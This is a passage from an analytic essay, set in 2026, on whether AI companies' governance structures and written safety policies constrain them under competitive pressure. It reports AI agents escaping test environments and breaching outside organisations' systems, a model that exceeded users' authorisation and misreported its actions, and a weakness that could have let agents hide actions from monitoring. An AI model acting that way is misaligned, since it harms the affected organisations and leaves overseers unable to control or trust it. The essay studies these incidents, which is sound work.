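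There is even less evidence from OpenAI. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and it had many reasons to consider doing so in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. It announced the pauses in its own name, so it is unclear whether the committee ordered them, approved them or heard about them afterwards. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit tax scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little.

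In the same article, Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that a decision to release a dangerous model go to the board. If managers can release a model without asking the board, the directors whom the trust elects may learn of it too late to object, much as OpenAI's directors did with ChatGPT.

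### Why quiet influence is hard to detect

A cautious decision is weak evidence that a board or trust has power if cautious managers would have made the same decision anyway. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic's trust is equally likely to be influential or powerless. She puts the chance of a limited release of a model like Mythos at 90 per cent if the trust is influential and 80 per cent if it is powerless. After a limited release, her estimate that the trust is influential should rise only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

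Minutes showing that managers had planned a general release until the trustees objected would be far better evidence. She might expect to find such minutes 20 per cent of the time if the trust is influential and 1 per cent of the time if it is powerless, so finding them should raise her estimate of the probability that it is influential to about 95 per cent.

Companies and the boards or trusts that oversee them both have reasons to keep their disagreements private. Admitting that trustees overruled managers may alarm investors, and managers may consult trustees less if the trustees publicise their victories. Privacy also lets a company take credit for oversight that never happened. To avoid this, a company could publish, a year or two late, how often its board or trust objected to a plan and how often the plan then changed. This would reveal little about its models.

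## Whether written safety promises hold when rivals advance

Disagreements between trustees and managers usually stay private, but AI companies publish their safety policies, so anyone can compare one version with the next. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most revealing example. Anthropic, which has a mission lock, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and withdrew the policy's central promise in February 2026 because of what competitors might do.

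### The original promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm until Anthropic had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment made no exception for competition, so Anthropic would have to wait for those safeguards even if a rival was about to overtake it.

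However, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay from June 2026, points out that the 2023 text required a pause only "implicitly", and that Anthropic reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. Many people overlooked this. One critic of the company recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses was bound to keep him from steering towards the sirens.

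Anthropic also loosened some details of its promises. In October 2024 it replaced several numerical limits with more qualitative ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, then to 1.7 a year later. At least one of the changes had a sensible purpose. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months and once finished three days late. Anthropic (2026) explains that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A company needs to be able to correct early mistakes in its promises, but if it can revise them alone, it can also remove a promise that has become burdensome.

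### When the new text calls for a delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the general pledge with promises that depend on Anthropic's competitors. The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at the time as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

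| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
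| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor cannot show that its model is safe | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not list the last situation, but it follows from the others and is the main one that people worried about an AI race have in mind.

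A promise to delay can also lapse before the safety work is finished. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs eight months to make a model safe. Its lead and its promise would both end after about six months, with two months of work left. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves similarly, taking only as many precautions as its lead allows.

Anthropic admits that it often won't know which situation it is in. Its promises to delay apply only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, so when it is uncertain, it usually has no duty to wait.

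The duty to delay does not cover biological weapons. If a model could help experts create a new kind of weapon, Anthropic plans to apply its existing protections to more uses. It recommends that the whole industry go further and stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing or misusing such a model, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

### What Anthropic offered instead

Version 3.0 introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for security and safety research. Anthropic calls them public goals and "not hard commitments", though it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it.

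Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a safety goal the company set in February 2026. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders who earn rewards for doing so in its bug bounty programme. It reported success in October 2026. Anthropic graded its own work, but the goal was specific enough for outsiders to ask whether the company had met it. Missing the goal would have embarrassed Anthropic but would not have delayed any model.

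Anthropic also promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Each one must describe the dangers of Anthropic's released models and some internal ones, assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The old policy required Anthropic to stay below a set limit, whereas a Risk Report lets the company explain why it is going ahead. Outsiders may learn more from the reports than they did before, but they have fewer fixed limits to hold the company to.

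### The case against pausing alone

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

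Suppose Anthropic's next model carries a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe now and 2 per cent after a pause. A rival's model carries 8 per cent, and only the first model to arrive matters. If the pause cuts Anthropic's chance of being first from 50 to 40 per cent, total risk rises from 5.5 to 5.6 per cent, and Kaplan is right. If a shorter pause makes the model equally safe but cuts that chance only to 45 per cent, total risk falls to 5.3 per cent.

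The argument therefore counts against a long pause much more than a short one. A policy that followed it would require Anthropic to pause for as long as pausing reduced total risk, even in a close race. Version 3.0 instead drops the duty to pause altogether. Anthropic could reply that nobody can estimate these numbers well enough to put them in a rule. That is true, but it also means nobody can be sure that a pause would make things worse.

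GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or stop, which gave the company an incentive not to do so. These judgements were already getting harder. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. That pledge was not about to force a pause, because crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned models, and Anthropic was already publishing similar reports.

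Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, with careful developers paused and careless ones racing ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up its promise in advance, so nobody found out whether the company would have kept it. That was more honest than keeping a promise it expected to break. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, GovAI largely agreed with Anthropic and noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguards.

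### Whether a promise that depends on rivals does any work

Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which Dario Amodei answered, includes version 3.0 because, in Mowshowitz's summary, it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* similarly argues that Anthropic can still pause but has freed itself from any obligation to do so. Version 3.0 restrains a developer that is far ahead of its rivals, which could wait anyway, but not one in a close race, which most needs a rule to hold it back.

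This criticism is mostly right, but a conditional promise can still help. It can restrain a clear leader, which is otherwise tempted to release early because it earns nothing from a finished model that it holds back. A promise to match careful rivals can also help if developers hurry only out of fear. Suppose two companies would both rather be careful, but each expects the other to rush. If each can see the other's precautions, a public promise to match them gives both a reason to slow down. The promise achieves nothing if one of them would rush whatever the other did.

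Anthropic's promise to match its rivals also becomes less likely to apply as the field grows, because every competitor at the frontier has to be able to show that its model is safe. If each one independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the promise applies 80 per cent of the time with one competitor and 33 per cent of the time with five.

Anthropic can change its written safety promises without warning. It only has to publish a new version by the day the changes take effect, so it could drop a rule and release a model on the same day. OpenAI, by contrast, must give California 21 days' notice before a change of control. A short waiting period for policy changes would burden Anthropic little and would give staff, trustees and the press time to object.

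Calvin also complained that Anthropic had created a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its main policy and had no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Anthropic uses documents like this to comply with laws such as California's SB 53. If Calvin's description is right, Anthropic's stronger promises are in its main policy, which it wrote voluntarily.

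### Four revisions and a threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, after readers asked about the wording, it clarified that it remained free to pause in situations its promises did not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. This gives some indication of Anthropic's intentions, but any company can pause whether or not its policy includes such a statement.

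The threshold for a highly capable model changed more. Anthropic decided that the threshold is met if AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If developers normally get the equivalent of 9 times more computing power each year, through more chips and better methods, doubling the pace means about 81 times more, because two years of progress fit into one. A model also meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

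In July Anthropic changed the threshold to exclude cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, since two threefold gains make a ninefold gain. The threshold is still not met, because progress is no faster than before. The exclusion fits Anthropic's aim of capturing the start of rapid self-improvement, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach and so delays the promises attached to it.

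An outside reviewer soon questioned whether Anthropic was late in declaring that its models had crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and a lot of unpublished data. Anthropic could redact secret information, but METR could disclose that it had done so.

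Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, which based this claim on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner considers the two statements compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

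Anthropic had thus reached, or nearly reached, the capability level for which it wrote its promises to delay, but those promises probably did not apply. Several developers had models of similar quality that autumn, so Anthropic was unlikely to have clear evidence that none of them would soon reach that level. It was also unlikely to have strong evidence that every competitor had catastrophic risk under control, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a few months earlier. The policy still required an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covered a highly capable model.

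GovAI's point about incentives is one possible explanation for Anthropic's openness. When the company announced in November that it had met the threshold, the consequences for it were far smaller than they might have been under the old pledge. Version 3.0 may therefore have made Anthropic more candid about danger while requiring it to do less in response.

Later that month Anthropic delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called a proactive step and not a reaction to a particular risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks the industry should slow down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Nobody outside the company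 can enforce that, because it depends on what Anthropic believes.

### What the board and the trust did

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes. As under the original rule, the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. The directors chosen by the trustees were still a minority of the board in February 2026, so they could not have blocked the rewrite alone.

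The policy's changelog does not record what the trustees advised. Whether they agreed to drop the pledge or objected unsuccessfully, the mission lock did not preserve the most important safety promise Anthropic had made. This does not prove Anthropic betrayed its mission, since a trustee committed to that mission could have found Kaplan's argument convincing.

Version 3.0 did give the trust the closest thing it has to a veto over the worse-rival argument. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic judges that AI is creating a high risk across the industry and its case for going ahead depends heavily on the fact that rivals would create much of that risk anyway. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

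Managers can avoid that veto by concluding that the risk is low. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide on their own and inform the board and the trust afterwards. A dispute like the one between METR and Anthropic over whether a model has crossed a threshold could therefore affect who makes the decision as well as how much care Anthropic takes.

Anthropic gave the trust further powers on 29 April, two weeks after the trust's appointees became a majority of the board. The trustees can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers, where in February it only had to consult them. They also receive regular briefings. In July, however, Anthropic loosened its rule on which employees must receive fully unredacted reports. The rule had covered all staff with regular clearance, but now requires only that at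 least 200 people receive them. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version omits something important.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the trust gained oversight of models Anthropic had already built, but no authority over whether to build the next one. That slightly understates the change, because Anthropic also has to justify continued development in its Risk Reports. Still, the trustees cannot order a delay or stop the board from rewriting the policy again.

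### Rivals in other companies' policies

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, under which an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards to the chief executive, as Stokel-Walker explains. In April 2025 OpenAI added a competitor clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

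OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, and the last is easy to meet if the rival is reckless. If OpenAI blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the rival blocks 50 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 60 per cent and still be more protective. The only remaining constraint would be its own judgement about overall risk.

OpenAI's 2025 clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2026 text in one respect, because it still applies when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can show that a rival has behaved badly, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it can show that it is well ahead or that its rivals are behaving well.

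Google DeepMind and Meta have no mission guardian, but in early 2025 they also took rivals into account in their safety policies. Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that it might not adopt them itself unless others did. Meta set its danger threshold at whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model that gave no more help than those already available would not meet it.

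| Company and date of text | Mission guardian | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust | It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | It may relax safeguards after a rival's unsafe release, on stated conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | None | It may adopt some safeguards only if others do |
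| Meta, February 2025 | None | It counts only the danger that its model adds to what is already available |

A company's structure is a poor guide to the wording of its policy. All four companies' policies make allowance for rivals, and Anthropic's text resembles Google DeepMind's at least as much as OpenAI's. Four policies from different dates are too few to rule out a weaker connection between structure and wording. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports GovAI's warning that companies which modelled their policies on Anthropic's may now copy its retreat. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made allowance for rivals about a year before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic was partly catching up with them.

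## What companies with and without mission locks did when safety was costly

In 2026 Anthropic lost military contracts because it refused to lift limits on the use of its models, and OpenAI interrupted its training twice and cancelled a release. Both companies have mission locks. Judging whether the locks contributed to these decisions requires knowing how much the companies gave up, what rivals without locks did in a similar position, and whether the guardians influenced the decisions.

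### What would count as proof

Here, a safety decision counts as costly only if a company that cared only about profit would have decided otherwise. Suppose a developer can earn $2 billion by releasing a flawed model, but estimates a 20 per cent chance of an accident that would cost it $12 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected cost of an accident is $2.4 billion, more than the release would earn, so even a board with no interest in safety should hold the model back.

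Comparing a company with its rivals helps to rule out causes that affect the whole industry. If every developer pauses after the same scare, the scare is a better explanation than any company's charter. The best comparison for a company with a mission lock is a rival that has none, faces a similar choice and has about as much to lose. Few such rivals exist. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a delayed model threatens them less than it threatens OpenAI or Anthropic.

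The guardians must also have made a difference, which means somebody must have wanted a different outcome. The guardians need not have voted on anything. Trustees might have encouraged a hesitant chief executive, or the lock might have stopped investors from reversing his decision.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes closest to meeting this standard. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked the company to remove these limits and it refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that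 President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, which let it bar contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work.

The two sides disagree about how much Anthropic refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the company also forbids battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Anthropic was not refusing military work in general, since American forces reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and later in the Iran war.

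The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that the government had to win only one of the two cases to create risks for contractors.

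Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work its contractors do for it, but the September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products.

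A US federal court ruled that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A mission lock can protect directors from shareholders who want more profit, but it does not protect a company from a government that wants a different product.

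The ruling could also affect companies that have no mission lock. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivering it, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. Most developers that sell to the government could also update their models, so any that builds restrictions into a model now has reason to fear a similar designation.

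Anthropic says that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It has an interest in making this estimate large while it sues, and no court has awarded damages based on it. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $69 billion a year in the third quarter, so a loss of $3 billion, for example, would be about 4 per cent. The sum at stake was a larger share of revenue in February, when the company was much smaller and could not know how far the government would go. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. It also warned that customers could delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, but investors still bought a record amount of its stock.

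The cost was probably real, but the comparison with rivals is weaker evidence for mission locks. At the end of February, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, although Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Musk's xAI, which has no mission guardian, had reportedly accepted the lawful-purposes standard a few days earlier. The contrast with xAI is what a believer in mission locks would expect, but OpenAI took the contract even though it also has a guardian.

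OpenAI and Anthropic may have disagreed less about which uses were acceptable than about who should decide. Anthropic wanted its own limits, which would hold even if the law allowed more. A contract that allows all lawful purposes relies more on the law and on the government's interpretation of it. The existence of a mission lock cannot explain the difference, because both companies had one.

There is little sign that Anthropic's trustees caused the refusal. The trust's appointees were still a minority of the board in February, and it was Amodei who publicly refused to back down. If investors privately urged him to settle, their lack of control may have made it easier for him to refuse. That would be an effect of the governance structure, but it would have come more from the founders' position than from the trustees'.

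In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. The company had the same trust, board and founders when it made both decisions, so its structure cannot explain why it kept one limit that hurt its business and dropped another. Competition is a better explanation. Turning away a customer loses revenue but does not delay the next model, and a pause would have delayed it.

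### The training pauses of August and September

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers got out of restricted test environments and into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. It had stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Neither step stopped Anthropic from selling Claude. The pause may have delayed later models, but after its agents entered strangers' computers, Anthropic also had strong legal and commercial reasons to find out why before continuing.

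OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It released its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

OpenAI paused training again after an agent gained unauthorised internet access on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped the affected training run about two and a half hours after its monitoring system raised an alert. It then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced the restart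 on 23 October.

The two pauses together lasted about 25 days. Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four months, so the pauses equaled roughly a fifth of that gap. This comparison probably overstates the time lost, because the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. A developer in a close race would still notice a delay this long, but would be unlikely to lose its place at the frontier.

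OpenAI also benefited from the September pause because the teams of agents it set to attack its own defences found previously unknown flaws, including one in a data-compression tool that many other companies use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. With so many organisations that might complain, even a company with no mission would have had good reason to stop and repair its systems.

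METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

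Part-time directors are unlikely to have ordered the first shutdown within two and a half hours, but the Safety and Security Committee had time to influence when training resumed.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI had designed the model to handle longer tasks with less human help. In tests, it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, and it was less reliable than its predecessor at reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the model did worse than the previous version in two safety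 evaluations, which the original report did not identify.

This decision probably cost OpenAI more than either pause. It gave up a finished or nearly finished product the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often announced new products. Rivals could use the extra weeks to attract customers. Outsiders can't estimate the lost revenue, though, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and remained on sale.

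The faults were commercial as well as ethical. A business that lets an agent change its files wants the agent to stay within its instructions and report its changes accurately. Jain described a trade-off, since OpenAI had also made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which some customers would have valued. But a company interested only in profit might well have decided that this version would cause too many complaints, especially while it was preparing to list on the stock market and was under investigation by California's attorney general.

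Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had made the model worse and to keep refining it, possibly for use in later versions of GPT-6. The September training incident involved a different model, so the pause and the cancellation were separate decisions about different problems.

### What Meta and Google did without a mission lock

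Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on 15 September that the company had held back Muse for several months to work on safety and security, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. By his account, the delay was longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene “la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo necesario”* (2026) describes the delayed product as Meta's personal AI agent.

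Zuckerberg argued that such care is in developers' interest because people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, and because a developer can face serious liability if its models cause harm. He also called the delay clearly the right thing to do, which suggests that he wants credit for acting on conviction as well as prudence. He holds a majority of Meta's votes, so he could accept the delay without persuading investors.

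The only evidence for Meta's motive is Zuckerberg's word. He gave this account in a post arguing that each company could handle safety for itself, days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Products run late for many reasons, and safety is a more flattering explanation than technical trouble. But if the account is roughly true, a founder without a mission lock delayed a product for several months because he thought safety required it.

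Google's case allows a closer comparison because four developers received much the same bad news at the same time. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular, which tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. Irregular regarded all the breaches as one issue. Each company then had to decide whether to tell the public.

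Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency. Google was the last of the four to disclose, in mid-September. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google thought public disclosure unnecessary because the three companies involved had suffered no harm. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, saying that Google made sure the three companies knew and that Google worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests. Press accounts of Google's response mention no pause in training.

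Anthropic, which has a mission lock, was much quicker to disclose than Google, but the lock may not be the reason, because their incidents differed. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* relays Google's claim that its model stopped on its own in all three cases, whereas Claude reportedly continued after recognising that it had reached real companies. A developer whose model continued has more to explain, and more reason to do so before someone else does. Google may also have judged its incidents less serious, and its view that they did not show a misaligned model is at least arguable.

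Disclosure also differs from a pause because it doesn't delay training. It can embarrass a company, but it may even improve the company's reputation for honesty. Google's slowness to disclose is therefore weak evidence about whether it would delay a valuable model if safety required it.

### Which explanations the cases can separate

A developer might have acted cautiously because of its mission lock, or because it feared lawsuits, damage to its reputation or action by regulators. Its founders might also have made the same choice under any legal form.

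The risk of being sued explains most of the pauses fairly well. Any of the four companies could face lawsuits after a breach of someone else's systems, and a developer may have to bear much of the cost itself. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, might be able to cover a catastrophic accident. But fear of lawsuits does not explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, because it was turning down uses that the Pentagon called lawful, and the refusal led to litigation.

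Fear of government doesn't explain that refusal any better, since the refusal provoked the most powerful customer in the country. It is a much more plausible reason for OpenAI's caution, given California's power over the company's restructuring and its approaching listing. If so, OpenAI's structure would deserve some of the credit, because California has unusual leverage over the company only because a charity controls it. California has no comparable agreement with Meta or Google.

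Concern for reputation is harder to rule out. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its attention to safety, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Publicly refusing to help with mass surveillance may have won it some of those customers, even though the designation drove others away. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it gained or lost overall.

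The founders' convictions could explain what Anthropic did at least as well as the mission lock does. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Someone who believes that can conclude without a trustee's help that some uses of AI are too dangerous to sell. The founders also wrote the company's mission and designed its structure, so while they run the company, their beliefs and the lock will nearly always lead to the same decisions.

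| Case in 2026 | Mission lock | Explanations that fit | What the case counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Yes | Mission lock, reputation, founders' convictions | Legal exposure and fear of government |
| Anthropic halts outside evaluations and pauses some training | Yes | All five | None of them |
| OpenAI pauses training in August and September | Yes | All five | None of them |
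| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | All five | None of them |
| Meta delays Muse | No | Legal exposure, reputation, regulators, founder's convictions | The view that only a mission lock can produce a long delay |
| Google changes its tests but discloses last | No | Lack of a mission lock, or a less serious incident | None of them clearly |

The sample is only six episodes at four companies, two with mission locks and two without, plus xAI's part in the Pentagon dispute. At least three of the episodes arose from the same series of security incidents, so they are not independent. Only the Pentagon dispute rules out much, and even it is consistent with three explanations.

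With only four companies, even a striking pattern could easily be chance. If the order in which they disclosed their incidents had nothing to do with their structures, a company without a mission lock would still have come last half the time. Even if both companies with locks had disclosed before the other two, that order would occur by chance one time in six.

In none of the six cases is there a publicly known disagreement between a company's leaders and the body overseeing them, so the cases can't show whether a mission lock had any effect beyond the wishes of the people running the company. One open disagreement would be more informative than more episodes of the same kind. For example, Anthropic's trustees might oppose a release that all seven founders wanted, or OpenAI's committee might halt a model that Altman had approved.

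## Whether shared rules can relieve the pressure

If mission locks fail mainly because rivals take whatever a restrained company gives up, a rule that binds every frontier developer might help a mission guardian more than any new power would.

### What changes when everyone has to wait

Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion from their next models if they released them at the same time. If one spends three extra months on safety tests and the other doesn't, the careful company earns $6 billion and its rival $14 billion, so being the only one to run the extra tests costs it $4 billion. If a rule makes both wait, neither can win customers by releasing first, and each still earns about $10 billion, three months later.

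A common rule also weakens the worse-rival argument. In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe was 10 per cent if the rival was first. If the guardian's company was first, the risk was 4 per cent with care and 6 per cent with haste. Suppose a rule cuts the rival's risk to 7 per cent and gives the two companies an equal chance of being first. If her company takes care, the total risk is then 5.5 per cent. If it broke the rule, the total would be at least 6 per cent even if her company were certain to win, so she should now vote for care.

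If a company could earn an extra $4 billion by being the only one to break a shared rule, its investors might still prefer to cheat. If regulators catch half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion to make cheating unprofitable. So the rule works only if outsiders can see what developers are doing and a regulator can impose penalties on that scale.

A company would still need a guardian under such a rule. If the law requires three months of testing and she thinks a model needs five, the company faces the same competitive pressure as before to skip the last two months.

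### Amodei's three steps

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter on pacing AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observed that much of the disagreement over pacing depended on how fast people expected AI to advance if nobody intervened. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

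Dario Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

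His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

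Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. That step lets outsiders verify that a company is keeping its promises, which any agreement to slow down would need, but it does not itself slow anyone down. The parts of the plan that would delay a developer therefore depended on other companies and on governments.

Sam Altman replied the same day that evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea" and that "we will do the same". Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing in that post.

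### What became of the evaluators

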